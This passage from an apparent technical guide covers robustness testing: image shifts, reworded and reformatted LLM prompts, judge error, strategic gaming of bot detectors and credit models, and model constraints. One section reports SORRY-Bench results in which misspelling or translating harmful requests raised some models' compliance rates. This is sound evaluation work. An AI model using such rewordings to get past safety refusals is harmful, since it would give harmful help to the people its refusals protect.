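The flips counted in an average rate may come from only a few images. In the test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which used eight sideways shifts per image, GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifts. If every image had an independent 8% chance of flipping on each shift, about 49% of the images would have flipped at least once. Only 19% did, and those images flipped on roughly four out of ten shifts on average.

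Images that are unstable for one model may also be unstable for others. GPT-5.5 flipped on 41 of the physics questions, and the much smaller Qwen model also flipped on 31 of those. A tester with a limited budget could therefore use a small model to look for questions likely to cause trouble, although this would miss the other ten.

Azulay and Weiss found that the flips were concentrated in unusual images. The same one-pixel shift of a cut-out square flipped almost no predictions for photographs that closely resembled the training set, such as a dog's face in the centre of the frame, but nearly 30% for the least typical photographs, such as a distant dog among other objects. A clinic whose patients or equipment are poorly represented in the training data may therefore have a much higher flip rate than the published average. It should run its own repeats and report the rate separately for each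 scanner and patient group.

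## Testing language models under reworded prompts

A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so a changed answer after a rewording may not be caused by the rewording. A tester can make the model always pick the most probable token by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. But this hides cases where two tokens were almost equally probable, and the answers may still vary between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure made accuracy vary between runs at temperature zero, with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points.

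Rewording tests have two further complications. No precise rule determines which prompts mean the same thing. Also, a second model, called a judge, often decides whether a reply counts as a target output, so the judge's mistakes can look like changes in the tested model's behavior.

### Separating sampling, wording and judge error

The basic control is to repeat the unchanged prompt. Suppose a model complies with a request with probability $p$, and with a reworded version of it with probability $q$. One reply to each version will disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two replies to the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two replies to the reworded version with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first leaves the part due to wording:

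$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, a reply to the original prompt and a reply to the rewording will disagree 34% of the time. Two replies to the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the rewording, an average of 30%. The change of wording therefore accounts for only 4 of the 34 percentage points. A tester who repeated only the original would subtract 18 from 34 and attribute 16 points to the wording, so she needs to repeat both versions.

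Judge error needs its own control. Suppose that the true compliance rate is 25% both before and after rewording, and that the judge misses 5% of compliant replies. If it also mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance, the measured rate is 27.5%. If it mistakes 20% of refusals for compliance when the prompts are reworded, perhaps because they are in another language, the measured rate rises to 38.8%, although the model hasn't changed. People should therefore label a sample of replies for each kind of rewording. If $u$ is the share of compliant replies the judge misses and $w$ is the share of refusals it mistakes for compliance, then

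$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - w}{1 - u - w}.$$

A judge's scores can also vary between repeated calls, and different judges can score the same text differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) called a judge repeatedly and attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within the same question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such repeats can't reveal how the wording of the judge's own instructions affects its scores. Measuring that effect requires rewording the instructions while keeping the replies fixed. The choice of judge may matter even more. When models from seven providers scored the same texts in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts accounted for an average of only 34.4% of the variation in scores across the qualities they scored.

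Messing measured several of these sources together on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored 141 replies from four leading models of late 2025. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but it affected some judges more than others, which added 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. Adding judges doesn't guarantee a correct result, because they may all make the same mistake.

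### Where equivalence ends

The choice of which prompts count as equivalent can reverse a study's conclusion. Messing tested models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with four wordings of the instructions. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. Replies to it were longer, and the token limit cut off many of them. If he had included it and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, wording would have explained 70% of the variance. Excluding it makes sense for measuring what the models know, but a company whose users often forget such instructions would want to include it.

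*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats small edits to a judge's instructions (typos, line breaks and synonyms) as noise, but treats a full rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation.

For longer rewrites, the tester can check each one against its original. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), one model rewrote 285 prompts, and two others independently compared each rewrite with its original. The researchers dropped the 23 rewrites that either checking model rejected or failed to judge properly. They didn't repair any rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which to keep. A tester who discards rewrites after seeing surprising answers will remove the changes she is trying to measure. Screening by models takes little effort, but the screeners may miss the same shifts in meaning as the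 model that wrote the text, so a person should still read a sample.

### The SORRY-Bench test

Cheon and colleagues applied their responsiveness test to SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. The target output was compliance, so a lower rate is better. They tested four open models from 2024, each with at most eight billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7. A judge model trained for the benchmark labelled each reply as compliance or refusal. The table gives compliance rates calculated from the original rates and the changes the researchers report.

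| Model | Original | Misspelled | Role play | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.7% | 54.4% | 12.7% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8% | 48.0% | 36.1% | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.4% | 62.5% | 48.7% | 61.4% | 48.5% |

OLMo complied least with the original requests, but its compliance rate rose by 31.7 points under misspelling and by similar amounts in both translations. Llama's rate changed by at most 2 points. Cheon and colleagues then tested whether each rate was below 40%, correcting for the four tests on each model. Llama passed all four tests, Qwen passed those for role play and Chinese, OLMo passed only the one for role play, and Phi passed none.

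The test plan called for 79 replies from OLMo and 159 from Llama, enough for 95% power if rewording left each model's compliance rate unchanged. That assumption is risky in a test of rewording. If misspelling had raised OLMo's rate only to 30%, still well below the 40% threshold, OLMo would have passed a test with 79 replies just 58% of the time. Qwen's original rate was so close to the threshold that its test needed more than 2,000 replies.

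Pooling several replies per prompt may also have made these tests too lenient. The reported rates suggest that the tests used only the planned numbers of replies, because 43 of 79 is 54.4% and 47 of 159 is 29.6%. If each reply answered a different, randomly chosen prompt, the calculation is sound, and Llama's rate in Chinese or French has an upper limit of about 36%. But if the 159 replies came from about 32 prompts, with five closely correlated replies to each, the upper limit would be above 40% and Llama would not have passed in either language.

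Cheon and colleagues conclude only that they can't ensure OLMo's rate is within the threshold, but their data support a stronger claim. Under misspelling, 43 of OLMo's 79 replies were compliant, which gives a one-sided lower limit of about 45%. If the replies are independent, OLMo's rate under misspelling is therefore above 40%.

Relying on one judge leaves some doubt about this result. Llama's measured compliance rate fell slightly under misspelling, so the judge can't simply be labeling refusals as compliance whenever a request is misspelled. But OLMo may have answered some misspelled requests with confused text that the judge labeled as compliance. Human labels for a few dozen of those replies would show whether this happened.

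The 40% threshold is also lenient, since Llama passed while complying with more than a quarter of the harmful requests. The models are too old and small for their compliance rates to be strong evidence about current systems. The comparison between OLMo and Llama is still useful, because it shows that one model can comply less often than another on the original wording but far more often after a rewording.

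### Changes of format

Even the layout of a prompt can change a model's answers. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues, first released in 2023, in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used classification tasks in which the first token of the reply is the answer. Format changes altered numbering and separators, for example replacing "Option 1:" with "Option i)", while text changes added typos, markup or invisible characters. Each task had 200 examples, each with 200 altered versions. Format changes lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by 17% to 26% of its original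 value, depending on the model.

These averages overstate the usual drop in accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. They also report how format changes affected Llama 3.1 8B on 24 tasks. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 23 points on the six selected tasks but by only 6 points across all 24, and it rose on eight of the 24.

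They attribute much of the loss to a systematic shift in the model's scores. Let $M(x)$ be the score for an answer on the original prompt, and $x'$ a randomly altered version. The *perturbation-induced bias* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x')\big] - M(x).$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when it is negative. It gives a score of 1 to a prompt whose right answer is "yes" and −3 to one whose right answer is "no". If reformatting lowers both scores by 2, the first answer becomes wrong, and adding 2 to every score corrects it. But if reformatting moves the first score to −1 and the second to 1, adding the same constant to both scores cannot correct both answers.

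Zhou and colleagues searched for a constant that improved both accuracy and stability on the training data, but found one in only 7 of 23 cases. So they fitted a second correction that varies with the input, using linear regression to predict the shift from the network's internal features. Fitting this correction requires access to the model's parameters and pairs of original and altered prompts, but not the correct answers.

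For Qwen 3 8B, this correction recovered 93% of the accuracy lost to format changes, averaged over the selected tasks. The average for Llama was only 20%, but one task pulled it down. Format changes lowered accuracy on that task by 2.3 points, and the correction lowered it by another 3.9, a recovery of −170%. The correction regained 61% of the total points lost across Llama's six selected tasks.

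The correction can also reduce accuracy on unaltered prompts. On one question-answering task with text changes, it raised Llama's accuracy on altered prompts by 2.3 points but lowered it on the originals by 36.3. It also made Llama less accurate on altered prompts in nine of the 24 format tasks. A developer should therefore use it only on tasks where it has a net benefit on held-out prompts, both original and altered.

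Written answers need a different version of the correction, applied inside the network. In a preliminary test, text changes lowered Qwen's score on school maths problems by 34 points. Correcting the features at layer 8 recovered 69% of that drop, but the same method at layer 32 made the drop larger.

### Margin certificates

Zhou and colleagues also use the shift to certify individual prompts. A prompt's *margin* is its distance, in the network's internal features, from the boundary where the model would switch from the right answer to a rival. Let $m$ be the margin of the original prompt, $\mu$ the average change in the margin under random alterations, and $v$ the variance of that change. If $m + \mu$ is positive, Chebyshev's inequality gives

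$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer}] \le \frac{v}{(m+\mu)^2}.$$

With $m = 3$, $\mu = -1$ and $v = 0.6$, the limit is 15%. A correction that removes the average shift but leaves the variance unchanged lowers the limit to 6.7%. Zhou and colleagues certify a prompt when its limit is at most 10%, so this prompt would qualify only after the correction. For format changes, the correction raised the share of certified examples from 9% to 56% for Qwen and from 8% to 17% for Llama. The models answered nearly all altered versions of certified examples correctly.

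These certificates cover random alterations of the kind tested and are not worst-case guarantees. The researchers estimated the range of shifts from half of the altered prompts, and that half may not include a rare format that causes a much larger shift.

These guarantees are also conservative compared with direct sampling. If a model answers 29 randomly altered versions of a prompt correctly, the exact test puts its error rate on such versions below 10% at 95% confidence, without access to the model's parameters. The difference is larger for claims about a whole population of prompts. With 70 examples, the highest accuracy the method can guarantee on altered prompts is about 75%, even if it certifies all 70. A tester who drew one altered version of each example and got 70 correct answers could claim at least 95% accuracy.

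### Results for current models

Recent measurements of how much wording matters for stronger models differ widely. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that the effect of wording persists across model sizes and reasoning settings and can change rankings. Messing cites its estimate that meaning-preserving changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance, compared with his own estimate of 2.7% on MMLU. The two figures are compatible because the share depends on the models, questions and rewordings a study includes.

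The best evidence for stability comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored between 97.8% and 98.0% whether it was given no added instructions, an expert persona or a constrained format. It passed all nine equivalence tests, each of which requires evidence that two accuracies differ by less than 2 points. The small models also showed no significant differences, but they passed none of the equivalence tests, so their results are inconclusive. A model that is right 98% of the time under both wordings can change its answer on at most 4% of questions, so even for the strong models, the evidence is limited to easy questions.

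*When Protection Overrides Consequences* tested four models on choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The 262 accepted rewrites of the prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices. The researchers grouped related prompts when calculating uncertainty intervals, because such prompts aren't independent. But they compared overall rates, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

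Scores on open-ended tasks look less stable. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the structural novelty of what models write, tested its original prompt against five rewordings, labelled A to E. The table shows four models' average scores on the original prompt and their lowest and highest averages on the rewordings.

| Model | Original | Lowest after rewording | Highest after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
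| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 3.80 (B) | 6.57 (A) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 3.80 (B) | 5.40 (A) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 2.13 (D) | 5.07 (C) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 1.80 (E) | 3.43 (A) |

Wording A raised all four scores and left the order unchanged. But Astra came last under wording D and first under wording E. Each model wrote only ten replies per rewording, so sampling noise may explain part of these differences. Repeated batches of ten replies to the original prompt would show how much the averages vary without rewording.

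### Ranking models from one run

When a benchmark uses only one wording, adding more questions can't remove the error due to that wording. Suppose each model's score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the other model's, and the choice of questions adds a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two models tested once each then has a standard error of

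$$\sqrt{2\,(3^2 + 1^2)} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

It would still be 4.2 with an unlimited number of questions, but averaging over ten wordings would lower it to 1.9. Only differences in how the models respond to a wording affect the ranking, so the tester should give every model the same questions and wordings and calculate an interval for the difference in scores.

Messing shows that the usual interval can mislead, using simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies. With 2,000 comparisons from one judge and one wording, a nominal 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the interval was wider and so contained that average more often. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing allowed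 for differences between harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A developer can also exploit this noise by submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 variants would add 56 points to a model's Chatbot Arena rating with one judge and one wording, and 32 points with three judges and five wordings.

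Whether to average over wordings depends on how the model will be used. A company that uses one fixed set of instructions should test models with those instructions and vary only the users' messages. If users choose the wording to get a harmful reply, each model's worst rate matters more than its average. In the SORRY-Bench test, the highest rate across the original and the four rewordings was 29.6% for Llama, 48.0% for Qwen, 55.7% for OLMo and 62.5% for Phi, so the model that looked safest on the original prompts ranks third.

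## Testing against people who adapt to the model

Most of the tests so far draw changes at random, but a bot operator or a loan applicant chooses which change to make, and can try again if it fails. If each try is an independent random draw from the possible changes, the probability that at least one of $k$ tries gives the target output is

$$1 - \big(1 - \rho(x)\big)^k.$$

A rate of 5% sounds low, but it gives a 51% chance of success after 14 tries and 95% after 59.

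This calculation needs the success rate for one particular input. An average of 5% over all bot accounts isn't enough, because it could mean that 5% of the accounts succeed on every try and the rest never do, in which case more tries make no difference.

To keep the chance of any success in $k$ tries below a small value $s$, the success rate per try has to be below about $s/k$. If an operator can make 1,000 tries and the platform will accept a 1% chance of a success, the rate has to be below one in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 random draws without a hit. Limiting the number of tries is often easier. With three tries, a rate of 5% gives a 14% chance of at least one success. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone with 20 accounts and three tries on each has 60 tries and a 95% chance.

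People who learn from each try need far fewer tries. Suppose a detector passes an account only if ten yes/no features all have the right values. Only one of the 1,024 combinations passes, so $\rho(x)$ is about 0.001.

| What the person can see | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with random tries | 710 for an even chance |
| Pass or fail, without repeating a combination | 512 for an even chance |
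| A score that rises with each correct feature | At most 10 |
| The rule itself | 1 |

With the score, she changes one feature at a time and keeps the changes that raise it. The rate is the same in all four rows, so it is a poor guide to how soon a determined person will succeed. If people share what worked, one success may also be enough for many of them.

### The best-response model

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, assume that the person knows the model and makes whichever change is best for her. If $b$ is the benefit of the target output and $c(x,z)$ is the cost of changing the input from $x$ to $z$, she chooses

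$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\; \Big[\, b\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(z) \in \hat Y\big] - c(x,z) \,\Big].$$

She stays where she is unless some change is worth more than it costs. (Hardt and colleagues code the two outputs as −1 and 1, so the benefit in their version is 2.)

Under this model, only the cheapest successful change matters. A bot account might have a rate of 60%, but if the successful changes all cost more than the account earns, no operator will make them. Another account might have a rate of one in a million, but the one change that succeeds might be free. A tester who can estimate the costs should restrict the action set to changes that cost less than $b$, then check whether any of them succeeds. Showing that none does requires either testing every such change or a worst-case proof.

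An example with one feature shows how gaming affects accuracy. A lender scores 1,000 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and applicants with scores of 10 or above are good risks. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising the score by one unit costs 0.5 without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Everyone less than 2 units below the cut-off therefore gains by raising their score to it.

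| Cut-off | Original scores of those who move | Bad risks approved | Total cost to bad risks | Total cost to good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 to 10 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 to 11 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 10 to 12 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Raising the cut-off by 2 makes the decisions accurate again but doesn't reduce the total spent on raising scores. The expense moves from the bad risks to the good ones, 100 of whom now have to inflate their scores to get the loan they deserve. Hardt and colleagues judge a model by its accuracy on people's original inputs, so this burden doesn't count against the model.

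The remedy also works only if the lender knows the cost. With a cut-off of 12, if a unit really costs 0.25, people will move up to 4 units and the lender will approve the 100 bad risks between 8 and 10. If a unit costs 1, people will move at most 1 unit and the lender will turn away the 50 good risks between 10 and 11.

With many features, the problem stays manageable if each input has a price that doesn't depend on where the person starts. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because this number is correlated with success at school. Parents can go from 50 books to 100 for the price of 50 books, even if nobody reads them. Everyone whose current input is priced within $b$ of the cheapest accepted input can then get accepted, and nobody with a lower-priced input can, so any published rule, however elaborate, works like a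 cut-off on price.

Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard without restrictions on how hard each change is for people to make. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment improves, is also intractable under a standard assumption. Both results concern designing a model. Testing an existing model is a smaller task because the model stays fixed while the tester looks for the easiest route for each person.

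Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the cost of changing a message to roughly reflect the revenue the spammer would lose, for example by removing the link the message was meant to promote. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would behave.

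### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant can respond to a model without gaming it. If she pays off her debts to get a loan, she may also become more likely to repay it. The lender should welcome that change, but a count of changed predictions doesn't distinguish it from gaming.

Past data often can't separate the two cases. Suppose 80% of borrowers with a savings account repay their loans, compared with 50% of those without one. The lender starts approving anyone with an account, and 1,000 people open one to qualify. If having an account helps people repay, perhaps by giving them a reserve for bad months, about 800 of the 1,000 will repay. If careful people tend both to open accounts and to repay loans, and the account makes no difference, about 500 will. The data, the model and the value of $\rho(x)$ are identical in both cases.

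*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that any procedure for designing models that encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem, which means working out how the outcome would change if someone changed a feature. It also proves a similar result for designing the cost functions that some earlier work on incentives requires.

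The lender could learn this by helping a random half of a group of applicants to open accounts and comparing the two halves' repayment rates. Without such an experiment, it has to rely on assumptions about why savers repay more often. A tester can at least sort the successful changes before counting them as failures, because a bot operator who escapes detection by no longer posting spam has done what the platform wanted.

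### Choosing a bot detector

Cheon and colleagues tested whether a platform could find a bot detector that is both accurate and hard to game. They used data on 3,431 Twitter accounts with 20 features each and trained 901 regression models, varying how strongly training penalized large weights. For each account that a model labelled as a bot, the target output was "human". They called a bot prediction gameable if its rate was at least 5%, and accepted a model if at most 10% of its bot predictions were gameable.

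They compared four ways of choosing a model. For each, they took the accepted model with the highest AUC on validation data. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random bot as more bot-like than a random human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives results on separate test data.

| Check for gaming | Models accepted | Gameable according to the check | Gameable under the full rules | AUC |
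|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 901 of 901 | – | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Use only features operators can't change | 370 of 370 | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
| Simplified rules | 687 of 901 | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Full rules | 76 of 901 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Removing every feature that operators can change prevents gaming, but it also makes the detector nearly useless. Checking with the full rules revealed a model that was a much better compromise, lowering the AUC by only 0.036. It was already among the 901 models, so the platform only had to identify it, with no special training.

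The simplified check was worse than no check because it gave false confidence in a model that was almost as easy to game as the unchecked one. It used a convex relaxation, which replaces the irregular set of possible changes with a larger, smoother one. The larger set includes impossible inputs, such as an account halfway between "has posted" and "has never posted". As in the earlier credit-utilisation example, adding inputs can lower the share that succeed, which is probably why the check gave a figure of zero for a model with 57.1% gameable predictions.

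The 9.9% figure counts only bot predictions with a certified rate of at least 5%, so it is not the share of bots that could escape. An account with a rate of 4% doesn't count as gameable, yet its operator would have an even chance of escaping within 17 random tries. Any number of the remaining 90.1% of bot predictions could have rates like that. Because the rate had to be certified, inconclusive tests probably counted in the model's favour.

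Cheon and colleagues also ignored how much effort each change takes. Their rules allow an account to have up to 35,000 posts, and they draw the changes uniformly. For an account with 200 posts, 97% of draws would add more than 1,000. Some predictions may therefore count as gameable only because of changes that few operators would bother to make. If a model responds to posting in a less regular way than these regressions do, the test could also miss an easy change that works only within a narrow range.

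All of these percentages depend on the rules being right, and the published table of rules has errors beyond those described earlier. It doesn't set a direction for the account-age features, so it allows an account to get younger. The ranking of the four approaches may well stay the same once the rules are corrected, but a platform should rerun the test before relying on the 9.9%.

### A field experiment in Kenya

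In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how people respond when money depends on a model's output. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded phone use, such as the number of calls and texts they made. The app resembled those that Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers.

In some weeks, participants got a reward for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In later weeks, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if a model predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. Some participants knew only what the model was meant to predict, while others also saw its exact weights and had a calculator to work out their earnings.

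The researchers compared a standard model with one adjusted for gaming. To build the adjusted model, they used the single-behaviour weeks to estimate how far people would shift each behaviour for a given reward, then chose weights that would predict well after those shifts. Disclosing the rule made predictions 23% worse with the standard model (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% worse with the adjusted model (standard error 4.2 points).

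An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), gives the typical prediction errors in dollars, averaged over three characteristics.

| Model | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | \$4.00 | \$4.93 |
| Adjusted for gaming | \$3.80 | \$4.31 |

The earlier version puts the adjusted model's loss at 8%, but this figure compares the adjusted model's error after disclosure with the standard model's error when secret. The adjusted model's error was 13% higher after disclosure than when it was secret. It still did better than the standard model after disclosure, but part of that advantage existed before anyone knew the rule.

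Knowing the rule also seems to have changed what people did. The income model rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. On average, participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner moved in the wrong direction, making about 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts a week. Those who saw the weights made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four averages is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the pattern is plausible.

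The rewards for single behaviours give clearer evidence. Each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by 0.5. The effect was statistically clear for three of the five behaviours the researchers list. They estimate that the number of outgoing calls is about 17 times as hard to shift as the number of outgoing texts. A standard model does not account for this difference, and it gave texts nearly four times as much weight as the adjusted model did.

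The income results are weaker evidence about whether such models are worth using. The standard model explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have raised the error by only about 1% on the original data, and nobody could have gamed it. Among people who saw the weights, the average shifts in behaviour were worth only about 13 cents each under the standard rule, but disclosing the rule raised the error on income by 63 cents. Either a few people changed their behaviour a lot, or the groups differed by chance. The errors with and without disclosure each come from fewer than 100 participant-weeks.

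The cost estimates also did not reliably predict the actual error. For the disclosed standard model, the predicted error on income was \$4.66 and the actual error was \$3.87. Averaged over all three characteristics, the predicted error was \$4.34 and the actual error was \$4.93. A tester who relies on estimated costs should repeat the calculation with higher and lower costs.

Few companies can run an experiment like this, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how far Kenyans would change each behaviour. The difficulty of changing each behaviour implied by their guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, but the guesses generally made the behaviours seem easier to change than they were. Such guesses could help a developer identify the riskiest features, even if they are too rough to predict how much gaming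 will occur.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The person at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as the person at the 10th. In the one-feature example, such a difference would mean that some applicants have a cost of 0.5 per unit and can gain by moving up to 2 units, while others have a cost of 0.2 and can gain by moving up to 5. A single cut-off can't correct for gaming when costs vary this much. To keep out every bad risk, the lender would need a cut-off of 15, which would turn away good risks with scores between 10 and 13 if their cost was 0.5 per unit.

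Such differences aren't always harmful. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming could improve predictions when the people who found it easiest were the ones the designer wanted to select. But a designer would have to measure that relationship before relying on it.

### Manipulation outside experiments

Real programmes also provide evidence of adaptation, by officials as well as applicants. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a census in Indonesia that added a question about owning a flat-screen television. In a follow-up survey, people underreported ownership by 16% to appear less wealthy. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for social programme eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

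The Indonesian case shows why an interaction model needs to cover false answers as well as real changes. A household can leave its television off a form instead of selling it, and loses nothing unless someone checks. A test that changes a feature only in ways its real value could change will miss this kind of gaming. In Colombia, a test limited to what applicants can do might have missed the role of officials.

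Keeping the model secret provides limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a model can leak and that outsiders can often infer its rules from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 news report of a fraudster who studied an African phone lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules, and took \$30,000 in one day. Retraining the model after each round of gaming may not help either. In one of their simulations, the retrained model kept alternating between two kinds of bad rule and hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds.

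More recent models create similar incentives. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a national health insurance system that asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own. A model predicts their income from the answers, and they pay a percentage of the predicted income. People who understate what they own may therefore pay less, which is a reason to expect gaming but not evidence that anyone has done it. An auditor could check by visiting a random sample of households and comparing what they own with what they reported.

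If people adapt to a model's cut-off, the scores may show it. In the one-feature example with a cut-off of 10, the best-response model predicts that nobody will be left between 8 and 10, and that about 100 people will have a score of exactly 10. Real data would be less tidy, but a gap just below the cut-off and a cluster at or just above it would suggest that people had adapted. To find out whether they had gamed the model or really improved, the lender would have to check whether the people in the cluster repaid as often as those with similar scores did before the cut-off became known.

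## Changing the model to limit how far it responds

If a model changes its output too often, the simplest remedy is to look for an equally accurate model that changes its output less often. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values can respond very differently to changed inputs. A developer can therefore train several dozen copies, discard any clearly less accurate than the best, test the rest on the same changed inputs, and keep the one with the fewest unwanted changes in output.

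The chosen model has only the guarantee that its test provides, and the pool may not contain an acceptable model. In the bot-detection study by Cheon and colleagues, about 8% of the candidates passed. If candidates passed independently at that rate, a pool of ten would contain an acceptable one 59% of the time, and a pool of 50 would 99% of the time. A larger pool doesn't help if all the candidates share a flaw, such as relying on surgical ink.

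### Removing or coarsening features

Removing a feature from a model's inputs guarantees that no change to it, however large, will affect the predictions, unless a remaining feature changes with it. For example, a bot detector that no longer counts posts may still count posted links, which tend to increase with the number of posts. Removal can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the bot study, a detector that used only features operators couldn't change was little better than guessing.

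Coarsening keeps the feature but rounds it into bands. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for each \$10,000 of income, so an extra \$500 adds 0.1 points. If the developer rounds income down to the nearest \$10,000, the same \$500 adds 2 points for people within \$500 of the next band and nothing for everyone else. With incomes spread evenly, 5% of people are that close, so the average response is still 0.1 points. Small errors in income no longer affect the scores of people in the middle of a band, but someone who knows where the bands begin can gain more from a small change.

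### Forcing the output to move one way

Sometimes the developer knows which way the output should move. A *monotone* model obeys such a rule for every input. If it is monotone in feature $j$, then raising that feature while the others stay the same never lowers the output:

$$x'_j \ge x_j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x).$$

A linear model's prediction never falls as a feature increases if that feature's weight is non-negative. For tree ensembles, the training software can enforce the same rule by rejecting splits that would break it and limiting the values of later leaves. A neural network satisfies the rule if all the weights on the paths from that feature to the output are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU.

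Monotonicity would have prevented two of the failures described earlier: the model that would approve an applicant only if his income fell, and the hospital model that predicted a lower risk for a patient with no motor response. It can also protect a bot detector when operators can only add posts. If the bot score never falls as the number of posts rises, and nothing else changes, a flagged account can't evade the detector by posting more.

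Monotonicity also makes a model easier to verify. In the small loan example with 12 reachable inputs, the score never falls when the applicant repays a loan or moves up a savings band. The tester can therefore check whether any change leads to approval with a single query at the best combination, where all loans are repaid and savings are two bands higher. If rules linking the features prevent the applicant from reaching every maximum at once, the tester has to query several best combinations.

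The rule constrains the direction of the response but not its size. It can also be wrong for a feature such as blood pressure. Very low and very high values are both dangerous, so a monotone risk model would be wrong at one end. The developer could instead apply the rule to two features, the distance below the normal range and the distance above it. The rule also doesn't cover linked changes, where a change in one feature comes with a change in another. An applicant who waits two years gains account history but also gets older, so her score may still fall.

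### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A developer can limit how far a neural network with many continuous inputs responds by building it so that its Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this, most of which use orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without stretching it, so multiplying the layers' constants avoids the huge overestimates it produces for ordinary networks.

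A developer can add a penalty during training that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but the weights may end up only approximately orthogonal, and then the strict limit no longer holds. Calculating the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix keeps the limit strict but adds computation to training. Changing the training steps so that the weights stay orthogonal also keeps the limit strict.

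With $F_y(x)$ as the highest class score, such a network provides a guaranteed radius from a single query:

$$R = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

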